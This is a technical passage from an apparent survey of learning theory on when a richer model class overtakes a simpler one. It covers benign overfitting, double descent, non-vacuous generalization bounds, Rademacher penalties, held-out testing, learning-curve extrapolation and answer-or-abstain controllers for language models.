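4. Normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a fraction δ of unusual samples. But if δ is at most 1/4, some sample and its reversed copy both remain, along with the classifier learned from the original.
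5. That classifier has a risk near 0 and an error of 1 on a sample that the bound must cover. The largest gap in the class is therefore nearly 1, even though the class contains only learned classifiers with almost no risk.

The ordinary norm estimate fails here too. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about √32, and the training margin is about 36. The term BX/(γ√n) is therefore √32/6 ≈ 0.94, and the bound is about 1.9, at every n.

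Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell like 1/√n as the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified the whole new dataset, even though it was as likely a sample as the original.

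Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that this failure is in the harmless direction. A low-risk classifier has high error on one sample, whereas a guarantee of low risk requires only that high-risk classifiers rarely have low error on a sample. The proof of the Rademacher theorem uses D(S), the largest excess of risk over training error, which measures only the harmful direction. D(S) is almost zero in the linear example because every classifier in the class has almost no risk.

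The Rademacher bound on D(S) is still large. Swapping the training sample and the ghost sample in the proof shows that 2 Radₙ(ℓ∘F) also bounds the average of the largest gap in the harmless direction. That average is close to 1 here, so the complexity must be close to 1/2 or higher. Bounds that treat the two directions differently could avoid this problem, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no standard tool that does so, and they show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds, discussed below, do not.

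In their example, a classifier that uses only the signal part predicts just as well with far fewer weights. The approximation gap is therefore zero, so the example does not show that selecting a model by its bound gives the wrong choice.

### Fitting noise without harm

Bartlett and Long's result concerns guarantees of good prediction in linear regression with more features than examples. The *minimum-norm solution* is the shortest of the many weight vectors that then fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error converges to it when it starts from zero weights and takes small enough steps. *Benign overfitting* is the researchers' term for an exact fit to noisy labels that still predicts well.

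Suppose y equals a feature x₁ of variance 1 plus noise of variance 1. The inputs also contain 100 million weak, irrelevant features whose variances add up to 100. With 10,000 examples, the minimum-norm solution gives x₁ a weight of about 0.99 and fits the noise in each label with the weak features. The combination of weak features that fits one label's noise is almost unique to that example, so it barely affects predictions for other inputs. The training error is zero, yet the risk is only about 1.0003, against a minimum of 1.

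Here the gap between risk and training error is about 1, so no valid bound on the gap can be small. A useful bound would have to cap the risk itself at a value near 1. Bartlett and Long prove that a bound cannot do this reliably if it must hold for a broad set of data sources and depends only on the learned function, n and the confidence level.

The proof pairs a benign source, in which inputs never repeat, with a source that draws all its inputs from a finite list sampled from the benign source's input distribution. Under the second source, some inputs appear several times in the training data, and the minimum-norm fit depends only on the average label at each. If the sample size is also random, merging these repeats gives a training set with the same distribution as one from a suitably defined benign source. The learned functions therefore have the same distribution too.

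The two sources have very different risks. With the finite list, a new case often repeats a training input. If that input appeared once in training, the function returns its noisy training label, so the expected squared error there is twice the noise variance. When the number of training examples equals the length of the list, about 37% of the listed inputs appear exactly once, and the excess risk is at least 0.37 times the noise variance. A bound that is valid in this case must be large for functions that are equally typical of the benign source. By the theorem, the benign source's true excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound stays above a constant in at least half of the samples. Besides validity, the theorem requires only that the bound not grow by more than a fixed factor when the sample size increases by up to a factor of two.

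Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned function itself. In the same type of regression, they prove that any class containing the learned function with probability above 2/3 has an average worst gap of more than 1.5 times the noise variance for some arbitrarily large n. Their remedy is to apply uniform convergence to a *surrogate*, a related function that is easier to analyse. For the minimum-norm solution, the surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The gap of the learned function then splits into three parts:

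- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the learned function, which equals the average squared noise;
- the risk of the learned function minus that of the surrogate, which a direct calculation controls;
- the gap of the surrogate, which uniform convergence controls.

In the example with 100 million weak features, the parts are about 1, 0.0002 and nearly zero. An analyst cannot compute this surrogate without the noise-free labels, so the method can explain good predictions but cannot certify a particular model. Negrea and colleagues also treat a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, where they obtain the surrogate by retraining on data with some of the randomness redrawn.

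*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies uniform convergence only to functions that fit the training data exactly and have weight vectors of length at most B. For normally distributed inputs with root mean square length X, the risk of every such function is at most about B²X²/n, apart from a correction that is small in benign cases. In the example, B² and X² are both about 101, so the bound is 101 × 101/10,000 = 1.02, only 0.02 above the lowest possible risk. The ordinary Rademacher bound on the gap between training and true risk starts from BX/√n = 1.01, and the factor 2 and the slope of the loss make it larger.

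This result does not contradict Bartlett and Long, because it assumes normal inputs. Inputs from a finite list repeat and are not normal.

### Does a low norm explain good predictions?

Researchers often say that large networks predict well because training tends to produce simple solutions, such as those with low norm. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this explanation owes its credibility to a different result. Classical theory proves that a small capacity of the model *class* limits the gap between risk and training error. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the *individual model*, and no theorem connects that simplicity to good prediction.

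Koehler and colleagues partly answer this objection by deriving low risk from low norm among functions that fit the training data exactly. But their result needs an assumption about the inputs, and the finite-list source gives an example without it in which a function with the same norm predicts badly. The result also doesn't explain why a low-norm function can fit real data.

Measured norms are also an unreliable guide to test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on a very large set of implicit features. The minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. But preprocessing changes the features, so the comparison is stronger evidence against using the raw norm than against using a properly scaled one.

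Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue more broadly that learning theory alone cannot justify any preference for simplicity. In their example, a learner sees that an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits, and so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 in arithmetic modulo 19. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so learning theory gives both classes the same guarantee on the generalization gap and does not determine which one contains the true function. Past experience cannot settle the choice without assumptions, because learning from past problems is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring short programs, given all the information already available, but the ideal version of this preference is not computable.

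For the choice between two models, the argument concerns Δ, which capacity bounds leave open.

### A regression whose curves cross twice

Benign overfitting also complicates the exact regression with 5 and 50 features. The earlier calculation covered only samples of more than 51 examples, and in that range the richer model overtakes the simpler one at 501. The minimum-norm solution extends the calculation to samples with fewer examples than features.

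Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*, give its exact risk for normal features. Let d be the number of features in the model, q the sum of their squared weights, and s² the variance of the noise, including the signal from omitted features. For n ≤ d − 2,

expected squared error = q(1 − n/d) + s²(1 + n/(d − n − 1)).

The minimum-norm solution can recover only the part of the true weights that lies in the space spanned by the n training inputs. On average, this part accounts for n/d of their squared length, which gives the first term. The second term is the noise plus the error from fitting it. When n is d − 1, d or d + 1, the expected error is infinite because some training sets make the fitted weights enormous.

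The five-feature model has q = 1 and s² = 1.1, and the fifty-feature model has q = 1.1 and s² = 1. The table uses this formula below each model's peak and the earlier formula above it.

| n | Five features | Fifty features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.800 | 2.099 |
| 5 | infinite | 2.104 |
| 11 | 2.200 | 2.148 |
| 12 | 2.017 | 2.160 |
| 25 | 1.389 | 2.592 |
| 45 | 1.241 | 12.360 |
| 50 | 1.225 | infinite |

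The richer model has the lower error up to n = 11, and the simpler one does from 12 to 500. They tie at 501, after which the richer model has the lower error again. No single n* describes this pair, and two error curves of the form a + C/√n cannot reproduce the pattern because they cross at most once.

The richer model's early lead has little practical value. Always predicting zero gives an error of 2.1, and both models do worse than that at n = 11. The fifty-feature model beats that baseline by less than 0.002 at n = 1, 2 and 3, and then not again until n = 97. It leads early only because the simpler model, with five features, reaches its peak error near n = 5, while the richer model is still far from its own peak and its weights are still small.

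The peak in error near n = d is an instance of *double descent*. The same peak appears when n stays fixed and the number of features grows. This peak is consistent with the bumps in measured learning curves, such as those Yan and colleagues found for linear discriminant analysis.

Tuned regularisation removes the early crossing. With ridge regression and the best penalty for each model at each n, an approximation from random-matrix theory gives errors of about 1.5 for five features and 2.0 for fifty at n = 11. Neither error curve has a peak, and the simpler model is ahead from the first example until the only remaining crossing, which moves from n = 501 to about 445. The move is small because the best penalty changes the fit only slightly when there are hundreds of examples.

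Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. In *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) ran gradient descent on a regression with more features than examples and k-th feature variance 1/k². The final solution's error could be more than 100 times the error earlier in training. On handwritten digits with 20% label noise, a network's test error was 2.88% at its best point and 19.9% at the end of training. They prove that when feature variances fall as a power of k faster than 1/k, the excess risk can go to zero if training stops at a suitable time, even though the final minimum-norm solution does not meet the conditions for benign overfitting. The sample size at which a richer model overtakes a simpler one therefore depends on when training stops, which a capacity bound for the whole class does not account for.

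### Bounds below 100%

Some recent bounds do give informative numbers for large models, but they often cover something other than the trained model.

Lei and Xie's bound is the closest of the Rademacher bounds to the theory here. It bounds the error of networks with one hidden layer by how far the weights have moved from their starting values. The bound fell below 1 on heavily overparameterised networks, and it applies to the trained networks without compression. A bound below 1 is not vacuous, but it can still be far above the actual error.

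Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, make the complexity depend on the training algorithm. They consider the updates an optimiser could make from its current state and measure how well the random errors in the gradient line up with them. Under a smoothness assumption, the result bounds how much a single update lowers the average loss on new data. It doesn't bound the risk of the finished model, so it cannot give a crossover sample size for two trained networks.

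*PAC-Bayes* bounds cover a random choice among models. The analyst fixes a distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for losses between 0 and 1, the average risk of a model drawn from Q exceeds its average training error by at most

√((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P. With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 gives a gap of 0.22, and a divergence of 500,000 gives a vacuous 2.2. Such a bound concerns the randomised predictor, which can behave differently from the single network that a user would deploy.

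*Compression* bounds replace capacity with the length of a description of the model. If a code fixed in advance describes the model in b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ models with descriptions of that length, so the bound for finite classes applies with ln N = b ln 2, plus small terms:

gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The Inception network's 1.65 million weights take 53 million bits to store at 32 bits each, which gives a bound of about 19 on the generalization gap with 50,000 images. A version that fits into 10,000 bits would have a gap of at most 0.26. The second bound applies only to the compressed version, and heavy compression can make that version less accurate.

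Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression in 2024 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for language models including GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. Than and Phan (2025) object in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that these bounds apply to modified versions of the networks. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the approach in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* to language models trained with rewards from automatic checks, such as tests that run the model's code. They train a strong teacher model, train a student to imitate it with as little as one adjustable number per weight update, and then round those numbers to a few levels. The student's description is on average 14,796 times shorter than the teacher's, and the student keeps 84–97% of the performance of standard low-rank fine-tuning.

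In four areas, including mathematics and programming, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the accuracy of the untrained base model and within 6–11% of the accuracy measured for the fine-tuned models. The base model is a class with a single function, so the student is guaranteed to have overtaken a simpler class at the sample size used. The bound does not guarantee anything about the larger teacher.

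A surrogate can also certify the original network. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the fact that a classifier can err only where a surrogate errs or where the two disagree. The classifier's risk is therefore at most the surrogate's risk plus the rate of disagreement, which can be estimated from new unlabeled examples. If the surrogate has a certified error of 10% and the two disagree on 3% of 10,000 new inputs, the original network's error is at most about 14%, after adding 1.2 points for sampling error in the disagreement estimate. Bazinet and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds for models including an image network on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 on product reviews.

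Than and Phan claim a bound for unmodified networks that needs only the training data. They divide the input space into regions and add terms to the training error that depend on how many examples fall in each region. They report non-vacuous bounds for all 30 ImageNet networks they tested, which have up to 600 million weights. For a Vision Transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3.

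The theorem cannot be right as stated. It allows any model that depends on the training data, but in the computable version the terms added to the training error do not depend on the model. Consider a lookup table that returns the stored label for every training image and a wrong label for every other image. Its training error is zero and its true error is almost 100%. With 1.28 million images spread evenly over 200 regions, the theorem would give an upper bound of about 28% on its true error, with 94% confidence. Bazinet and colleagues make a different criticism and classify these bounds as vacuous. The figures could be valid if the analyst computed the bound on held-out examples, but an ordinary test-set estimate would then be much tighter.

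Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, do use held-out data. They freeze a language model and replace the activity in one layer with a combination of a few features from a fixed dictionary. The penalty in their bound grows with the number of dictionary features used rather than the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound became non-vacuous at about 50,000 held-out samples. They acknowledge that a standard bound on the frozen model's loss would be tighter, and offer theirs as a link between performance and the internal features. Their bound is therefore a weaker guarantee for choosing between two models than a simple held-out test.

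### Why a tighter bound can still rank models wrongly

A bound can be informative about each of two models and still rank the worse one first. Suppose network A has training and test errors of 10% each and a description of 20,000 bits, while network B has errors of 14% and a description of 2,000 bits. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the compression bound is 47% for A and 26% for B. Both bounds are correct and far below 100%, but they rank B first. If the errors and description lengths stayed the same, the bounds would rank A first only above about 2 million examples.

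Rana and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare optimisers by using both lower and upper bounds on the decrease in loss. They call one update better only if its lower bound exceeds its rival's upper bound, and otherwise leave the comparison open. They also give a counterexample in which comparing only the lower bounds is misleading.

A bound with the wrong absolute size could still be useful if it rose and fell with the true error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied settings such as width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, trained the networks to the same training loss, and checked how well more than 40 measures ranked the generalisation gaps. Several norm-based measures correlated negatively with the gap. Measures of how sensitive the training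 loss is to small changes in the weights, including some derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best.

However, an average correlation can hide failures under particular changes. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, reanalysed this kind of experiment by looking at the worst case over many such changes, for example a change of width at a fixed learning rate and dataset. Some measures predicted well on average, but every one of them failed completely for at least one change, predicting the wrong direction for the gap. Moving from a simple model to a richer one is also such a change, so a measure that succeeds on average may still favour the wrong model for a particular pair.

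## Deciding between the two models with real data

Both n* and the guaranteed overtaking size depend on the approximation gap Δ, the difference in risk between the best functions in the two classes. Training returns other functions, so an analyst cannot measure Δ directly from the data. The analyst can try to estimate Δ or compare the trained models in a way that does not require it.

### Estimating the approximation gap

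Let r1 and r2 be the lowest risks in F1 and F2, so that Δ = r1 − r2. To prove that Δ exceeds some value, the analyst needs a lower bound on r1 and an upper bound on r2.

The upper bound on r2 is easy to get because every function in F2 has a risk of at least r2. The analyst can train one on part of the data, measure its error on the rest and add a margin for sampling error. A lower bound is harder because it must hold for every function in the class at once, including those that training never finds. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) investigates when a useful lower bound exists if nothing is known about the data source. The answer depends on the class's *interpolation capacity* N, the largest sample that it can always fit perfectly.

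The lowest training error in the class is, on average, no higher than the lowest risk. If losses lie between 0 and 1, McDiarmid's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the lowest risk is at least the lowest training error minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If the class cannot fit the n training examples, this lower bound is positive at some confidence level 1 − δ, though possibly a low one.

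If N is far larger than n², no useful lower bound exists. The reason is the finite-list construction that Bartlett and Long used for benign overfitting. Draw N examples from the true source and treat that list as a second source. Some function in the class fits the whole list, so the lowest risk under the second source is zero, and a valid lower bound must be zero with probability at least 1 − δ. A sample of n examples from the list looks like a sample from the true source unless it contains a repeat, which happens with probability at most n²/(2N). Under the true source, a valid lower bound is therefore positive with probability at most

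δ + n²/(2N).

With n = 1,000, N = 100 million and δ = 0.05, that is 5.5%. Ignoring the data and reporting a random positive number 5% of the time would do almost as well.

When N lies between n and about n², the answer depends on the class. For linear functions of d normally distributed features, N equals d, and the limit is δ + ½√(n/(d − n − 1)). With 1,000 examples and 100,000 features, the limit is 10%, so a useful bound is out of reach even though d is only a tenth of n². For functions that take at most m different values, such as regression trees, a positive bound is possible at 95% confidence with 1,000 examples and m up to about 135,000. Some function in the class always fits the 1,000 examples exactly, but a function fixed before the sample is drawn very probably gives two of the examples the same prediction, so it cannot match 1,000 different outcomes. This holds for the best function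 in the class too, so its risk must be positive. The bound can be tiny, though. If the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its simplest version is a squared error of only about 10⁻¹⁷.

F1 is usually too simple to fit the training data, so r1 has a lower bound. The earlier CIFAR-10 example compared an Inception network that had 14% test error with a small class that had 60% training error. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the two sampling margins total about 0.02, so Δ is at least 0.44 with 95% confidence.

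This calculation gives a positive answer only when the richer model's test error is already below the simpler model's training error, and by then the richer model has overtaken. It therefore cannot show that Δ is positive before the crossover, when knowing n* would be most useful. The analyst also cannot rule out a large Δ, because that would require a lower bound on r2, and F2 may be rich enough for Müller and colleagues' impossibility result to apply.

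Assumptions about the source can help. In the regression with 5 and 50 features, the sum of squared training residuals divided by n − d is an unbiased estimate of each model's lowest risk, so the difference between the two is an unbiased estimate of Δ. At n = 200, where the richer model is still well behind, this estimate of Δ has a mean of 0.1, the true value, and a standard deviation of about 0.07. The true crossover is at 501 examples, but an estimate one standard deviation too low would put it at about 1,700, and one standard deviation too high at about 310.

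### Penalties from random labels

Structural risk minimisation does not need Δ, because the two training errors already contain some information about it. In Koltchinskii's version, the penalty on each class is twice its empirical complexity plus a confidence term. If both classes have the same confidence term, the analyst chooses the richer class only when

training error of F1 − training error of F2 > 2 × [Radₛ(ℓ∘F2) − Radₛ(ℓ∘F1)].

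With capacity constants of 1 and 4, the richer model has the smaller error bound only if its training error is lower than the simpler model's by more than 0.15 at 1,600 examples, or by more than 0.05 at 14,400.

The rule uses the same bound as n* but can switch to the richer class much earlier, because a richer class fits more noise. If the labels are close to coin flips, the lowest training error in a class is below its lowest risk by about the complexity of its loss class. The difference in training errors is therefore about Δ plus the difference in complexities, so the rule switches once Δ exceeds the difference in complexities, rather than twice that difference. That happens at n*/4, or 3,600 examples here.

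Lozano, in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, describes how to compute the penalty for classifiers:

1. Flip each training label with probability 1/2.
2. Run ERM on the new labels, and again on their opposites.
3. For each of the two functions, average its losses on the original labels, with a plus sign for flipped examples and a minus sign for the rest.
4. Keep the larger of the two averages, ignoring signs.

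With 10,000 examples, one round of flips gives a result within 0.027 of its average with probability at least 95%.

Each class needs two extra training runs, and for many classes nobody knows an efficient way to find the lowest training error on random labels. A search that doesn't reach this minimum underestimates the complexity of the class. If the underestimate is larger for the richer class, the rule will switch to that class too early. Koltchinskii notes that the size of the underestimate is often unknown, so he proposes an iterative procedure that computes the penalty over a finite pool of functions generated during the search, instead of over the whole class.

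*Model Selection and Error Estimation*, by Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, uses a related penalty, the *maximal discrepancy*, which needs one extra run of ERM. It is the largest difference, over the functions in the class, between a function's error on one half of the sample and its error on the other. To compute it, the analyst flips every label in the first half and runs ERM on the whole sample. If the lowest training error is e, the discrepancy is 1 − 2e, so an error of 35% gives 0.30. *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation*, by Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011), found that both penalties give reliable but loose error bounds for linear classifiers, and that a tightened version still works for choosing a model.

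Koltchinskii's guarantee takes the form of an *oracle inequality*, which compares the rule with an imaginary adviser who knows the data source. Let W be the average largest gap between risk and training error in a class. The adviser could pick the class with the best balance between its lowest risk and W. With high probability, the risk of the function that the rule selects is at most the smallest value, over all the classes, of

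lowest risk in the class + 5W + (6t + 2)/√n,

where t sets the confidence level. For two classes at 95% confidence, t is about 2.6, and the last term alone is 0.17 at 10,000 examples. The inequality therefore limits how bad the choice can be, but it does not guarantee that the rule picks the better of two models whose risks differ by 0.05.

### Held-out data

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi show that any reliable estimate of the learned function's risk can replace the Rademacher penalty. The simplest estimate is the error on m examples held out of training.

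On each test example, the difference between the two models' losses lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average difference is within τ of the true difference in risk with probability at least 95% if

m ≥ 2 ln(40)/τ².

That is about 2,950 examples for τ = 0.05 and about 73,800 for τ = 0.01. Capacity does not appear in the formula because the test examples were not used to choose either function, so the number is the same for a model with ten weights as for one with a billion.

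These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance. If two classifiers disagree on only 10% of cases, the variance is much smaller, and a normal approximation needs only about 150 test examples to estimate a difference of 0.05 to within 0.05.

Holding out a test set leaves less data for training. If an analyst has 16,000 examples and keeps 2,950 for testing, the models train on 13,050. If the crossover is at 14,400, the comparison could favour the simpler model even though the richer one would do better when trained on all 16,000. This mistake would raise the risk only slightly, since two models so close to their crossover have almost the same risk.

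Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour, Andrew Ng and Dana Ron compared choosing a model by penalty with choosing it by held-out data in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (1997). In one of their test problems, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and class d contains the functions that switch between two labels at most d times. This is one of the few problems in which a computer can quickly find the function with the lowest training error and calculate its exact risk.

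According to Lozano, a penalty based on VC dimension did worse in their experiments because the complexity it selected approached the correct value slowly as the sample grew. Multiplying the penalty by a constant below 1 reduced the error on small and moderate samples but raised it on large ones. For problems about which nothing else is known, Kearns and colleagues recommended cross-validation, which selects the model with the lowest error on held-out examples. Bartlett and Mendelson cite the work of Kearns and colleagues as evidence that no fixed penalty is effective for every problem.

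Lozano then tested whether a penalty computed from the data avoids this weakness. The correct function switched labels 99 times, noise flipped 20% of the labels, and the samples ranged from 50 to 2,000 examples. The Rademacher penalty gave a lower error than the VC penalty up to about 1,300 examples and nearly the same error beyond that. It did as well as the held-out method up to about 900 examples and better on larger samples.

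The held-out method reserved only 10% of the data for testing, at most 200 examples, so its estimates were noisy. The problem suits Rademacher penalties unusually well, because a computer can solve the random-label problem exactly. Lozano also left out the factor 2, so the penalised error is not a guaranteed bound on the risk. The experiment covers one problem with ten trials per sample size, and it supports the penalty as a practical criterion more than the theorem.

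For large neural networks, a test set is much more useful than the Rademacher rule. The rule rejects the Inception network at every sample size the network can memorise, but a test set of a few thousand images is enough to show that the network predicts well.

### Predicting a later crossover

Testing on held-out data compares the two models only at the training size used. If the simpler model is ahead at that size, the analyst may want to know whether ten times as much data would change the ranking. One method is to fit a formula to each model's measured learning curve and extend the formulas until they cross.

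Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, reviewed methods for extrapolating learning curves. By far the most common formula is the inverse power law, a + c·n^(−α), with a, c and α fitted to the measured curve. They stress that the formula that best fits the observed sizes often doesn't predict best at larger sizes.

The regression with 5 and 50 features shows that this can fail badly even without measurement noise. An inverse power law has three unknown numbers, so it passes exactly through three points. The table shows the result of fitting it to the exact errors at three sample sizes.

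| Sizes used for the fit | Predicted limit, 5 features | Predicted limit, 50 features | Predicted crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 150, 300 | 1.101 | 1.128 | None |
| 100, 200, 400 | 1.101 | 1.068 | 549 |
| True values | 1.100 | 1.000 | 501 |

With data up to 300 examples, the extrapolation implies that the richer model never overtakes the simpler one, although it does so at 501 examples. With data up to 400, the predicted crossover is off by only 10%. The error of the fifty-feature model falls steeply just above 51 examples and slowly later. No inverse power law has that shape, so the fitted limit includes some estimation error that more data would remove.

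Repeating the measurements would not reveal that the fitted curve comes from the wrong family. Mohr and van Rijn point out that when the noise is zero, the usual range around a predicted curve also shrinks to zero, even if the true curve belongs to another family. They know of no method that explicitly accounts for uncertainty about the family. An analyst can check for a wrong family by fitting the curve without the largest sample size and comparing its prediction with the error measured at that size.

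Medical researchers face the same task when planning how many patients to recruit for a prediction model. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, report that extrapolating from pilot data has had variable accuracy, and that adding similar data from other sources has improved that accuracy. They also distinguish the sample size at which a model reaches a target on average from the size at which it does so with high probability, such as 80%.

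In the regression example, the two models have equal average error at 501 examples, so the richer model beats the simpler one for only about half of training sets of that size. A normal approximation suggests that it wins for 80% of training sets at roughly 600 examples.

Irregular learning curves are another source of error, because a fitted formula that always falls cannot reproduce a peak or a second crossing. Error also depends on how far the curves are extrapolated. Predicting the crossing in the patent data from a pilot study of a few thousand examples would have required extending the curves beyond 100,000.

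### Rules for when a language model should answer

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, derive a sample-size threshold from measurable quantities and compare it with results on real tasks. A *controller* decides what a language model does with each question. The model can answer directly, retrieve supporting information first, defer to a stronger model, or abstain. They compare four nested classes of controllers:

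- fixed actions, which treat every question alike;
- partition routers, which sort questions into a few groups and assign one action to each group;
- instance-level controllers, which choose an action from the features of each question;
- prior-gated controllers, which follow an outside signal when it is confident and otherwise use one of the simpler types.

The threshold concerns a simple instance-level rule. A score ranks the questions by how likely the direct answer is to be right, and the rule sends the lowest-ranked fraction q to a fallback such as abstaining. This pays off if the share of wrong answers among those questions exceeds a break-even value, which depends on the costs of wrong answers and of the fallback. Let β be the margin above break-even and A the AUC of the score. The data show reliably whether the rule helps, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

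n ≥ 2A(1 − A) ln(2/δ)/(qβ²).

The derivation treats the direct answers to the nq lowest-ranked questions as independent trials. Under the theorem's assumptions, their measured error rate has a variance of at most A(1 − A)/(nq). Bernstein's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but uses the variance, then shows that the sampling error stays below β when n is large enough. Halving β quadruples the required n, just as halving Δ quadruples n*. But the formula has no capacity constant, because it treats the score as fixed. It gives the number of examples needed to verify a gain and leaves out the estimation error from learning the score.

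Jiang and colleagues tested the first three classes on four benchmarks. Their loss adds up wrong answers, unsupported statements and running costs, with a loss of 1 for abstaining. HallusionBench and A-OKVQA contain questions about images, FOLIO tests logical reasoning, and SMS-Spam tests spam detection in text messages.

| Benchmark | Examples | Threshold | Fixed action | Partition router | Instance-level |
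|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 203 | 1,898 | 0.7520 | 0.7195 | 0.7546 |
| HallusionBench | 920 | 23 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | 0.8970 |
| A-OKVQA | 1,145 | 45 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | 0.3805 |
| SMS-Spam | 1,114 | none | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |

The theory's prediction matched the winner in each experiment. On FOLIO, the sample size was about a ninth of the threshold, and the coarser router beat the instance-level controllers, which did slightly worse than a fixed action. On HallusionBench and A-OKVQA, the sample sizes were far above the threshold, and the instance-level controllers won. On SMS-Spam, another action was better than answering directly for only 0.9% of messages, so no controller could gain much.

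Four benchmarks are a small test, and only FOLIO lies below its threshold. Jiang and colleagues deliberately gave the FOLIO controllers 12 features, compared with about 40 on the image benchmarks, and a weaker score raises the threshold. They also calculated the quantities in the formula from the same data they used to compare the controllers, so the matches are not forecasts.

The margins are also uncertain. The reported variation comes from reshuffling the same examples, so it does not show how much the result would change with new ones. With 203 examples and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality can resolve only differences of about 0.19 or more, and the router's lead on FOLIO is 0.035. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller than 0.19, but the experiment does not measure it. On A-OKVQA the two classes were nearly tied, and cross-validation within the training data chose the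 router in 10 of 25 rounds.

Parts of the theory are also rough. The exact condition depends on the share of wrong answers among the lowest-ranked questions, but the calculations use the AUC instead. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the error rate, so the formula can give it a positive margin when the break-even value is below 0.5, as it is on HallusionBench. For FOLIO, the estimated best possible gain is 0.065 for routers and 0.024 for instance-level controllers. The instance-level class contains every router, so its best possible gain cannot be smaller than the routers'. The 0.024 therefore describes only the simple rule with one fallback.

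A separate test on 5,000 TextVQA questions, which ask about text in images, supports the fourth class. Controllers that used the recognised text as an outside signal reached a loss of 0.821, against 0.845 for the best simpler class. The simpler classes had no access to that signal, so the advantage comes from extra information and would not necessarily disappear or grow with sample size.

None of the benchmark experiments varies the sample size, so they do not show an instance-level controller overtaking a router as data accumulate. Simulations come closer to testing this. In one, the measured gain had the correct sign 95% of the time at roughly 43% to 69% of the formula's threshold, which suggests that it is cautious by a factor of about two. In another, Jiang and colleagues trained routers and instance-level controllers on 150 to 4,800 simulated examples. Which did better depended almost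 entirely on how informative the features were about each question, rather than on the number of examples.
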